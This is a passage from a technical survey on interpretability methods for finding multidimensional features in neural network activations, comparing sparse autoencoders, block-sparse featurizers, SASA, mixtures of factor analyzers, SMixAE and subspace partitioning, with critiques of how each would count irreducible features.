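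Capture is provably possible if the dictionary contains k atoms that exactly span the feature's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of atoms in the whole dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so all atoms have to be at least 70 degrees apart. Real dictionaries break the similarity limit. When Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the atoms of a published SAE for Mistral 7B, they found clusters linked by similarities of at least 0.5. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized search for the best atoms. It therefore gives little reason to expect capture in practice.

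To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Every activation was a sum of four of the 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents, and measured how well a few atoms could reconstruct each shape.

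The SAEs captured the shapes best within a narrow range of active latents. With very few active, they shattered the shapes, and with many, redundant latents fired on every point and diluted the shapes. The capture score peaked at about four active latents. This is surprisingly low, because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average and four shapes therefore need ten or eleven, so even the best SAE can't have spanned every shape present. Another sign of capture, the pattern of which latents fire together, was clearest at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the number of dimensions needed.

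Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They then selected atoms one at a time for each known curved feature, such as days, years, colours and temperature. Averaged across features and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the dimension of the feature's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

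*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where most of the team works, gives the labels "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" for two of the atoms the team selected for temperature. Each label describes its own latent well, but neither shows that the two are ends of one scale. If scored separately, both latents could have high interpretability scores, so a good score does not rule out tiling.

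The measurement probably overstates the dilution. Suppose an SAE represents a circle perfectly with four latents, one for each end of two axes. The procedure of Bhalla and colleagues picks an atom, removes its direction from what remains to be explained, and then picks the next. Once it has picked the atom for "east", the atom for "west" adds nothing, because the two lie on the same line. With two atoms selected, this perfect SAE would score 0.5 out of 1, and it would gain the other 0.5 only when the procedure happened to pick the opposite atoms. Michaud and colleagues found this same solution, with two latents per dimension, so some of the apparent dilution may be an ordinary basis with non-negative values.

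Despite this objection, the activity patterns show real tiling. Many latents for years from 1900 onwards respond smoothly to a limited range of years and overlap with their neighbours. But the same SAEs also contain latents that fire on years with a particular last digit, and others that follow the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 doesn't cover a local piece of a curve, which suggests that the network may store a year partly as two simpler features, a digit and a decade. If so, some of the splitting correctly describes the network and isn't a failure of the SAE.

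### What a count of latents can reveal

The number of latents that respond to a feature puts an upper limit on its dimension. Ten atoms span at most ten dimensions, so a feature that ten latents reconstruct well can't have many more than ten. This limit is loose, as with the character counts, and there is no matching lower limit, because an SAE can use any number of latents on a two-dimensional feature.

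Going from a count of latents to a count of multidimensional features is even harder. In the published SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded selectively to names of months. Twelve of these made the largest contributions at different points around the ring. An SAE might well use about twelve latents to tile a continuous circle of months, but it would also use about twelve if it had found a separate feature for each month. The two cases can't be distinguished by the number of latents, though only the circle would add to the prevalence of irreducible features.

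The number of latents that represent a feature also depends on how common the feature is. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, this number is proportional to the feature's frequency raised to the power 1/(1+β). With β at 0.05, a feature that is ten times as common as another of the same shape gets about nine times as many latents. A large share of tiling latents could therefore mean that a network has many multidimensional features or a few very common ones.

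Researchers can learn more from which latents fire together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each latent was on or off and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for all the others. Latents that capture a feature should have positive links because they fire together. Shattering should produce negative links because the latents fire at different times, and dilution should produce a mixture of both.

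In a small test with three latents each for days, colours and temperature, these links sorted the latents into the right groups. Similarity of direction, which earlier work had used to find the weekday circle, did not. This makes sense because atoms that span a plane can be at right angles, and atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. A search based on angles could therefore have missed multidimensional features, which is one possible reason the search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B found so few. When Bhalla and colleagues ran their method on all the latents of one SAE, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a scale of scientific uncertainty that they had not been looking for.

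Even these links can't show that a feature is irreducible. Latents for different dog breeds also rarely activate together, since a text about a poodle is seldom about a beagle, so they would have the same negative links as latents that tile a circle. Unlike a circle, though, breeds are a mixture of one-dimensional features. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the activations themselves fill the space between one latent's region and the next.

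## Building a dictionary from blocks of directions

When an SAE spreads a circle over many latents, researchers have to find and group those latents after training. A block-sparse dictionary does this grouping during training. Like an SAE, it reconstructs an activation as a sum of atoms, but its atoms come in blocks that switch on and off together, so a single block can represent a whole plane.

### An activation as a sum of points in subspaces

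Fel and colleagues begin with much the same model of an activation as Engels and colleagues, a sum of a few points that each lie in their own low-dimensional subspace, and add some noise:

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + noise

The b columns of the matrix Dᵢ are the atoms of block i, and zᵢ is a list of b coordinates that locates a point in the subspace those atoms span. Most blocks have zᵢ equal to zero. If one block spans the plane containing the weekday circle, its coordinates are zero when the text mentions no weekday and give Tuesday's position when the text is about Tuesday. When b = 1, the formula becomes the sum an SAE computes, except that zᵢ may be negative.

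If we know x and the atoms, the most probable coordinates depend on what we assume about them beforehand. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is off, with all its coordinates exactly zero, with probability 1 − p. With probability p it is on, and its point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the most probable coordinates minimize

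½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V / p)

where V is the volume of the ball in b dimensions. To see why, take the negative logarithm of the probability. The noise contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². A block that is off contributes −ln(1 − p), and one that is on contributes −ln p + ln V. Switching a block on therefore adds ln((1 − p)V / p), and multiplying everything by σ² gives the formula. The position of the point inside the ball doesn't appear, because the prior is flat there. So the penalty limits how many blocks are active and leaves the coordinates inside an active block free.

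For example, suppose each block is on 1% of the time, with R = 10 and σ = 1. A three-dimensional block has a cost of 12.9, while three one-dimensional blocks have a cost of 7.6 each, or 22.8 together. A feature that always needs three coordinates therefore has a lower cost as one block, and a feature that needs only one has a lower cost as a single latent.

The form of this penalty is better justified than its size, because the calculation compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a probability density, which depends on the units. If we measure the same activations in units ten times as large, so that R is 1 and σ is 0.1, the penalty for the three-dimensional block relative to the noise variance falls from 12.9 to 6.0. This matters little in practice, because researchers set the number of active blocks themselves.

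The assumption that blocks switch on independently is more worrying for language models, where many features are special cases of others. For example, "Potatoes" is a special case of "Food". Fel and colleagues, who worked on image models, suspect that block sparsity would fit language or video badly. A block-sparse dictionary for a language model could therefore do poorly even if the model has many multidimensional features.

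### Earlier work and a misleading name

Fel and colleagues trace the idea to several older methods. Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learns subspaces of a preset size. Each unit outputs the total energy in its subspace, which discards the position within it. A block-sparse dictionary keeps that position, which makes it useful for studying circles. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006 for regression with grouped variables, penalizes the sum of the groups' lengths, ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …, and so removes weak groups entirely.

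Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, studied the case where the dictionary is known and only the coordinates are unknown. Their greedy method picks the block that best matches the signal, fits the signal with the blocks chosen so far, and repeats the search on the remainder. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, give the full proof that this method finds k active blocks in at most k steps, provided that no two blocks come too close to sharing a direction. In interpretability, the dictionary is also unknown. Theodosis, Tolooshams and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, studied this harder problem for a shallow autoencoder and proved that if the data come from a group-sparse model, gradient descent brings the weights close to the matrix that generated the data.

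The name "group-sparse autoencoder" can also mean something unrelated. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) groups *inputs*, such as a picture and its caption. If latent i has value zᵢ for the picture and wᵢ for the caption, the training loss includes the sum of √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²) over all latents, which encourages the same latents to be active for both. This is the group-lasso penalty, but each latent still has a single direction. The results concern whether pictures and text share features, so they don't show how many features are multidimensional.

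### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of active blocks by brute force is infeasible, because there are roughly 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 active blocks from 4,096. Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. All three use the linear decoder x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … but compute the coordinates differently.

The *vanilla* version extends a TopK SAE from latents to blocks:

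1. Multiply the activation by an encoder matrix and add constants, which gives b numbers for each block.
2. Compute the length ‖zᵢ‖ of each block's list of numbers.
3. Keep the k longest lists unchanged and set the others to zero.
4. Decode, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

An extra loss term trains the k runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the chosen blocks missed, so that fewer blocks fall out of use.

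Step 3 needs a safeguard because a block can be selected more often without contributing more to x̂. If we double a block's encoder weights and halve its atoms, its contribution stays the same, but ‖zᵢ‖ doubles. Fel and colleagues prevent this by capping the total size of each block's atoms. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead multiplies ‖zᵢ‖ by the size of the atoms before ranking the blocks. Neither fix is complete, because large coordinates can still produce a small contribution. If a block has two unit-length atoms 10 degrees apart, the coordinates (1, −1) have length 1.41 but add a vector of length 0.17 to the reconstruction.

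The *Grassmannian* version removes this problem by requiring the atoms in a block to have unit length and be at right angles to each other. (A Grassmannian is the mathematical space whose points are subspaces.) It has no separate encoder:

zᵢ = γDᵢᵀx

Apart from the factor γ, ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace, so the method keeps the k subspaces onto which the activation has the longest projections. Training slightly disturbs the right angles between directions within a block, and Fel and colleagues restore them every 20 steps. However, the encoder can't correct for overlap between blocks. If two chosen blocks share a direction, each reconstructs the same component of the activation, and the sum contains it twice. The factor γ is the same for all blocks, so it can adjust only the overall scale. A vanilla encoder has its own weights and can learn to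 correct for this overlap.

The *group-lasso* version has the same free encoder as the vanilla one but replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold θᵢ for each block, which it learns in training:

zᵢ → max(1 − θᵢ/‖zᵢ‖, 0) · zᵢ

With a threshold of 1, the coordinates (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrink to (2.4, 3.2), whose length is 4. The coordinates (0.6, 0.6) become zero because their length, 0.85, is below the threshold. The number of active blocks can therefore vary from one activation to the next. The loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the blocks' lengths. Fel and colleagues apply this penalty only while the number of active blocks exceeds a target, which they regard as a practical device.

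Unlike the L1 penalty, this penalty does not encourage tiling. The vectors (0.707, 0.707) and (1, 0) both have length 1, so adding a diagonal atom inside the block would not lower the penalty.

### What the coordinates inside a block mean

All three methods decide whether a block is active from its length alone. They have to, because a subspace has no natural axes. If we rotate a block's atoms and rotate its coordinates to match, the block contributes exactly the same vector:

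Dᵢzᵢ = (DᵢQᵀ)(Qzᵢ)

for any rotation Q. Suppose a rule kept individual coordinates above 0.5. It would keep one coordinate of the point (1, 0), but two if we described the same point with axes turned by 45 degrees. The distance from the origin is the only property of a single point that no rotation changes. A rule that selected coordinates separately would also turn the block back into b ordinary latents.

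A single coordinate of a trained block therefore has no meaning by itself. Another training run could find the same subspace with different axes, if the encoder rotated with them. So Fel and colleagues first read the block's length, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and then the position, which gives the feature's value, such as which day or which shade. To plot the positions, they align the axes with the principal components of the block's contributions. These axes are stable for an elongated cloud but not for an evenly filled circle, which has the same spread in every direction.

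Because the directions within a block can be rotated freely, an active block's coordinates are almost never exactly zero. An active block of width six therefore adds six to L0, even if its feature varies along a single line. Whether a block is active depends on the length of its coordinate vector, so feature values near the origin look the same as the feature being absent. For example, if a feature fills a disc, its block will tend to be inactive for points near the centre.

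An ordinary SAE applies ReLU to its latents, but applying it inside a block would restrict the block to the cone between its atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular, this cone covers a quarter of the plane for two atoms, an eighth of the space for three, and a sixty-fourth for six. Representing one circle would then take several blocks, defeating the purpose of using blocks. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account of the work, that removing ReLU mattered for all three versions.

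Signed coordinates can cause an undercount of features when the width is one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network may store two rare features in exactly opposite directions. A ReLU SAE needs a separate latent for each, but one signed latent can represent both, with positive values for one feature and negative values for the other. Fel and colleagues use signed latents in their baseline SAE so that the dictionaries differ only in width. This makes the comparison of reconstruction fair, but a count of signed latents could miss up to half of the features stored in opposite pairs.

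### SASA and its recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, or SASA. It also keeps the blocks with the longest coordinate lists, but adds a penalty that discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs. Write Eᵢ for the part of the encoder that produces block i's coordinates. The product DᵢEᵢ is then the complete map from an activation to the block's contribution, and the loss is

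average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖_* + ‖D₂E₂‖_* + …)

The symbol ‖·‖_* denotes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the map passes each independent direction. Training keeps a direction only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so a block of width six could shrink to two dimensions if its feature is two-dimensional. The GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 blocks of width six, with 20 active at a time, and the Mistral 7B dictionary has 4,096 blocks of width eight, with 10 active.

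They prove a recovery theorem for a simplified case with a single feature, where only one block may be active at a time. The feature's values are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, with d at least two. The blocks are at least d wide, and λ is positive but less than t²/d. Under these conditions, every solution with the lowest possible loss assigns almost all of the feature's values to the same block, and that block's map spans exactly the feature's subspace.

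This result depends on the penalty. For a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, a single block that covers the circle achieves a loss of 0.19. If two blocks each handle half of the directions, each still needs two dimensions but is useful for only half of the points, and the lowest possible loss is about 0.33. With λ = 0, both arrangements would reconstruct the circle perfectly, so limiting the number of active blocks would not by itself keep the circle in a single block. The vanilla and Grassmannian versions have no comparable penalty.

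The theorem's assumptions hold for an evenly filled circle, but not for seven separate clusters, a thin curve that bends through six dimensions, or a feature that varies in strength. The theorem also describes only the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

The larger gap is superposition. A real activation is a sum of several features, so the encoder has to pick out several blocks at once. Dalili and Mahdavi point to the older result for a known dictionary, where the greedy search finds the right k blocks if

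k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

and μ is the largest cosine between directions in any two blocks. For ten active blocks, μ has to be below about 0.053. When they measured a trained GPT-2 dictionary with ten active blocks, the median over pairs of its 500 busiest blocks was 0.131, so the guarantee wouldn't apply there even with the greedy search. SASA doesn't use that search either. Its encoder scores all the blocks in one step, and Dalili and Mahdavi say that proving it selects the right ones is beyond their present work.

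The theorem also does not show that SASA keeps different features apart. If two features lie in perpendicular planes, the nuclear norm of one four-dimensional block that holds both equals the sum of the nuclear norms of two separate blocks. The penalty is therefore the same either way, but the merged block takes up only one of the k active places, which favors merging features that often occur together.

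The penalty may also hide dimensions of rare features. Consider a block that handles one feature, which occurs with frequency p and has variance v along some direction when it is present. If the block passes a share w of that direction, its part of the loss is

pv(1 − w)² + λw

The best w is zero unless pv is greater than λ/2. Suppose λ is 0.002 and the feature has variance 1 along one direction and 0.2 along another. If the feature occurs on 1% of tokens, the block keeps both directions, but if it occurs on 0.2%, the block keeps only the stronger one. The same two-dimensional feature would then count as one-dimensional only because it is rarer. A tester who uses SASA to estimate prevalence should train some dictionaries without the penalty and check whether rare blocks gain dimensions.

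### Choosing the width

Ideally, the width of each block would match the dimension of the feature it represents. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to achieve this by training a Grassmannian dictionary with 128 blocks of width one, 38 of width two and 90 of width three on artificial data. The wide blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors, so they were selected even for one-dimensional features. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's width favoured the narrow blocks too much, and two other schemes also failed. They calculated that the correct assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss, but training didn't find it because moving a feature to another block temporarily raises the loss. For now, a feature's dimension can't be inferred from the width of the block it ends up in.

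The alternative is to give all blocks the same width and then measure how many dimensions each one uses. The width should be at least the dimension of the subspace spanned by the largest feature of interest. A weekday circle that varies in intensity, for example, needs a width of at least three.

Extra width lets unrelated features merge into one block, which biases the count even if a later test for irreducibility works perfectly. In the invented layer with 5% two-dimensional features, merging the one-dimensional features in threes raised the two-dimensional features' share of blocks to 14%. Rejecting the merged blocks as reducible doesn't bring that share back to 5%, because each merged block still counts as one unit instead of three.

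With extra width, a block's measured dimension also depends on which measure is used. In the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that average stable rank levelled off at around three even when blocks were 16 wide. At that width, the *effective rank*, which they computed from the entropy of the variances, was about ten for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks and about three for group-lasso blocks. The two measures can differ this much because stable rank gives weak directions little weight. For example, a block with variance 1 along one direction and 0.13 along each of fifteen others has a stable rank of 2.95 and an effective rank of about 11.

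Fel and colleagues conclude from the stable ranks that most concepts in image models are multidimensional. This may well be true of the blocks they trained, but an average stable rank of three is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show what share of blocks have a stable rank above one, and a block can reach three with one strong direction and many weak ones. The mean stable rank also varies between networks. It was about 5.3 for blocks of width 16 in the robot-control model MolmoAct2.

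A sensible procedure is to train at several widths, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and see where the number of dimensions in use stops growing. The main count can then use a width slightly above that level. If the estimated prevalence keeps rising at larger widths, merging is the likely cause.

### Choosing the number of blocks and how many are active

The number of blocks limits how many features the dictionary can hold. Researchers often give a block-sparse dictionary the same number of atoms as an SAE, which leaves it with far fewer units. With 24,576 atoms, an SAE has 24,576 latents, but SASA's dictionary for GPT-2 has only 4,096 blocks. If the layer has more features than that, the blocks must merge some or leave them out, and those left out will mostly be rare. The measured share of irreducible features then describes only common features. Adding blocks brings in rarer features but also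 lets one multidimensional feature split across several small blocks. Fel and colleagues say this splitting is why the advantage of blocks over single directions shrinks as the dictionary grows.

The number of active blocks, k, should match the number of features present in a typical activation, but nobody knows that number. If k is too small, the dictionary has to merge features or drop them. SASA's setting for Mistral 7B allows 10 active blocks, whereas the published SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with has about 285 active latents. If those latents stood for only 50 separate features, each active block would need to represent five of them.

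When k is too large, features split across several blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial activations contained four features each, and every feature split when they raised k from four to eight. Some features split even at the correct k, and changing the number of blocks didn't prevent it. The two halves of a split feature usually lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes the effect on a prevalence count hard to predict. A six-dimensional feature that splits into two three-dimensional halves counts twice, but a circle that splits into two perpendicular lines becomes two one-dimensional blocks and disappears from the count. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a different selection rule, Tournament Top-K, which goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted.

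A fixed k also assigns the same number of blocks to a comma as to a word full of meaning. Choosing the longest blocks across a batch of activations avoids this by letting some activations have more active blocks than others. Dalili and Mahdavi did this for Mistral 7B, as did the robot study. With either rule, the number of active coordinates, b × k, should stay well below the dimension of the layer, or the dictionary could reconstruct almost anything. Fel and colleagues kept this number to at most 384 in a layer with 768 dimensions.

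Since the right k is unknown, the tester should estimate prevalence over a range of values. Fel and colleagues' grid for DINOv3 is a reasonable template. It covers 8 to 64 active blocks, 4,096 to 32,768 total blocks, and widths from 1 to 32. If the share of irreducible features were 4% at one end of such a grid and 30% at the other, the tester should report the estimate as 4% to 30%.

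## Alternatives built on local regions, partitions and curved surfaces

A block-sparse dictionary assumes that each activation is a sum of points from a few subspaces. If that is wrong, the dictionary may miscount features even if a tester sets its width carefully. Three other recent designs also use multidimensional units but start from different assumptions. A *mixture of factor analyzers* assigns each activation to one region of the space, SMixAE encodes it with small nonlinear autoencoders, and *neighbour-distance minimization* divides the whole space into orthogonal subspaces. A design is useful for estimating prevalence only if it can show that a network's features are all single directions when they are.

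### Regions with a centre and a spread

Factor analysis is an old statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. A mixture of factor analyzers uses many such models, one for each region of the data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of this kind to language models. An activation in region i has the form

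x = cᵢ + Wᵢz + noise

where cᵢ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wᵢ are the main directions in which its activations vary, and z is a list of coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve. Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten columns. The noise has its own variance for each entry of the activation, and all regions share these variances. Each region is therefore an elongated cloud, and the density of all activations is a weighted sum of clouds:

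p(x) = π₁N(x; c₁, S₁) + π₂N(x; c₂, S₂) + …

Sᵢ = WᵢWᵢᵀ + Ψ

N is the Gaussian density, Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, and πᵢ is the share of activations that region i accounts for.

Training starts by clustering 4 million activations with k-means to get the initial centres. Gradient descent then adjusts the centres, directions, noise and shares together to maximize the probability of 100 million activations from a large text collection. This objective has no sparsity penalty and doesn't directly minimize reconstruction error. For a new activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced it. The reconstruction is the average of the regions' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

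Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions are narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", and others cover a broad theme, such as film and television genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000. Neighbouring regions often have related meanings. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. One concept can therefore be spread across many regions, much as one circle can be spread across many SAE latents.

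### How much of the evidence comes from the centres

The mixture did well on a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate the part of an activation that holds a given piece of information. The tasks concern an entity's continent, language or country, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. An automatic procedure selects the units that seem to carry the information, and the test is whether intervening on them changes the model's answer as expected. The mixture beat SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model. It also beat a supervised masking method on five of the eight, although the best supervised method usually did better than the mixture.

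For Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues also repeated the test with the centres alone, so that the procedure couldn't select any of the directions within regions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | SAE | Full mixture | Centres only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 |

On the first three tasks, the directions within regions add nothing. The mixture's lead there comes from identifying which region an activation is in, so it isn't evidence that features need several dimensions within a region. On the multiple-choice task, the directions are essential, but the result doesn't show whether the model needs ten of them or one. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, because Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's training data and took the SAE scores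 from the benchmark's paper.

The steering experiments used only the centres. Shafran and colleagues had each model continue the words "I think that" while they moved its activation part of the way towards a centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αcᵢ

GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the continuation matched the region's description and how fluent it was. On Gemma-2-2B, the median score was roughly double that of SAE latents. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about a third higher, with weaker results at layer 8. Part of the gain may come from the fact that moving towards a centre also removes some of the activation's previous content, whereas steering with an SAE latent only adds a direction.

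The most striking difference was in interpretability, where the mixture averaged 0.96 and SAEs 0.29. Shafran and colleagues split each activation into its parts, judged whether each part made sense in context, and calculated the share of the parts' total length that came from those that did. But the mixture has only two parts to judge, a centre and an offset from it, while an SAE has many. The score also doesn't account for whatever the reconstruction leaves out. A broad label such as "film genres" is easy to satisfy, and plain k-means clustering might score well too.

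### One region or several features at once

Suppose feature A contributes the vector (1, 0) to an activation and feature B contributes (0, 1). When both are present, the activation is (1, 1). A mixture with one region centred on (1, 0) and another on (0, 1) can't produce this point from its centres because its weights add up to one. An equal blend gives (0.5, 0.5). Fel and colleagues explain that the weights represent uncertainty about which single region produced the activation, and can't represent two features being present together. They describe the mixture as a block-sparse model with exactly one active block. It did poorly on their artificial sums of curved features, but much better when they added its subspaces together instead of averaging them.

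Bhalla and colleagues call their model an "additive mixture of manifolds", which is confusing because the model is a sum, in which several curved features can contribute to the same activation.

A mixture can still fit (1, 1) by giving that combination its own region, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Twenty features that are present or absent independently have about a million combinations, and the largest of these mixtures has 32,000 regions. So a region has to group activations that share something prominent, and represent the other features with its directions of spread.

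This makes a prevalence count based on regions hard to interpret. Counting regions with more than one dimension gives 100%, because the researchers gave every region ten. But under the definition of Engels and colleagues, none of the regions in the fitted model are irreducible. The coordinates within a region follow a Gaussian distribution, so a rotation can always make them independent. Every region is therefore separable, and so reducible, whatever its rank.

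A tester could check whether the real activations in a region depend on each other in ways that the Gaussian does not capture. But a large continuous circle would appear in a mixture as a chain of neighbouring regions, each covering one arc. To count the circle as one feature, the tester would have to group the regions after training, which is the same problem that blocks were meant to solve. Shafran and colleagues find related regions by linking each centre to its nearest neighbours and following the links outwards. This works for exploring a theme, but it gives no rule for where one feature stops and the next begins.

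A mixture suits a feature made of separate states. If the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B is really seven clusters, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, seven regions describe it well.

### SMixAE and nonlinear encoders

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 as a step towards finding curved features in language models without supervision, lets several units contribute to the same activation. Its units are small autoencoders, called experts, that each compress their input to a few numbers. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

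1. Multiply the activation by a matrix, add constants, and apply a LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones.
2. Divide the resulting numbers among the experts, and compress each expert's share to b numbers, its bottleneck.
3. Across a batch of activations, keep the experts whose bottleneck vectors are longest and set the others to zero.
4. Expand each remaining bottleneck with the expert's own matrix, and pass the results through a decoder that all experts share.

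The main difference from a vanilla block-sparse featurizer is the LeakyReLU, which allows an expert's coordinates to be nonlinear functions of the activation. In the vanilla version, a block's coordinates are linear functions of the activation until the selection step. However, the decoder as described consists only of matrices, so each expert's contribution still lies in a flat subspace of at most b dimensions.

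A flat decoder is an advantage for a prevalence count because it needs two bottleneck numbers to represent a circle, which agrees with a definition of dimension based on subspaces. With a curved decoder, the angle alone would be enough. An expert that used only one number could then represent either a circle or a straight line, so bottleneck width would no longer distinguish them. A curved decoder might reconstruct activations better and still be worse for counting.

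According to Fel and colleagues, the SMixAE paper already notes that the method fails on the kind of artificial data they use, where each activation is a sum of several curved features. They improved the method by removing the LeakyReLU and selecting experts separately for each activation, which makes it very similar to a vanilla block-sparse featurizer. Because they report the two changes together, it's unclear how much of the failure came from the nonlinearity. The tester still has to choose the number of experts and the width of the bottleneck, and both choices can affect the count, as they do for blocks.

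### Dividing the whole space

Neighbour-distance minimization assumes that a network stores variables, each of which takes one value at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that a network can pack the values of one variable into a few dimensions because those values never occur together. Values of different variables can occur together, so the network should keep the variables at right angles to avoid interference. The activation space would then divide into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable.

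Their method searches for this division as follows:

1. Choose sizes d₁, d₂, … that add up to the dimension of the layer.
2. Rotate all activations with an orthogonal matrix R, and cut the rotated coordinates into pieces of those sizes.
3. Within each piece, find every activation's nearest neighbour and measure the distance to it.
4. Adjust R to make these distances as small as possible on average.
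5. At intervals, estimate how much information each pair of pieces shares. Merge pairs that share more than a set threshold, and continue until no such pair remains.

Short distances between neighbours suggest that the space has been divided correctly. Suppose one variable has three values, stored as three rays in a horizontal plane, and another has two values, stored along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of a point on one of the rays and a point on the axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, which is the correct subspace for the first variable, the activations lie on three lines and have close neighbours, whereas projected onto a vertical plane they spread over an area and their neighbours are further away.

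There is also an argument from information theory. The dependence among the pieces h₁, h₂, … of an activation h is their total correlation:

T = H(h₁) + H(h₂) + … − H(h)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Rotation doesn't change H(h), so lowering the entropy of the pieces makes them more independent. Points in a low-entropy distribution tend to have close neighbours, although Huang and Hahn offer this only as a heuristic.

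They first tested the method on a small network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network stored the groups in two perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, and the method separated them almost perfectly. However, it gave each group six dimensions, because the sizes of the pieces must add up to 12 and so had to include the two unused dimensions. A piece can therefore have more dimensions than its features use.

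Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 small, using five cases in which earlier research had found where the model stores a piece of information, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They replaced the contents of one subspace with its contents from a modified input and measured the effect on the output. If the division is good, one subspace should account for most of the effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all subspaces have equal effects and close to one when a single subspace dominates. Averaged over the five cases and three ways of scaling the effects, the coefficient was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of SAE latents, and 0.21 for random subspaces.

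The advantage over SAE clusters depends partly on the scaling. Without adjustment for the size or variance of the subspaces, the clusters scored higher in two of the five cases, 0.73 against 0.63 and 0.74 against 0.50. Huang and Hahn also reported results for the settings that scored best on these same tests, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are more persuasive because they separate two mechanisms. Huang and Hahn gave it texts containing the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a prompt for the field of his prize. The model can repeat the claim or rely on what it learned in training, and it repeated the claim about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a text about an invented person, about whom the model had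 learned nothing. After this change, the model repeated the claim every time. When they instead disrupted the link to the earlier false claim, changing this subspace had no effect, but changing another, 64-dimensional subspace did. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mattered mainly for one mechanism.

The GPT-2 results also suggest that a sum suits language models better than a mixture. For one occurrence of the word "a", Huang and Hahn found the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text and the topic in four separate subspaces. A mixture would have to sort such activations by one of these properties and treat the rest as variation within each region. That could explain why some of its regions correspond to a particular word and others to a theme.

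### What a partition counts

The pieces of a partition are at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than the layer has dimensions. In GPT-2 small the limit is 768, while SAEs for the same model often have about 25,000 latents. Huang and Hahn's method has a much lower limit because it starts with pieces of at least 32 dimensions and only merges them, which gives at most 24 pieces in GPT-2 small and 48 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A piece that holds the current token must therefore contain many features, and the number of pieces measures how many broad variables there are.

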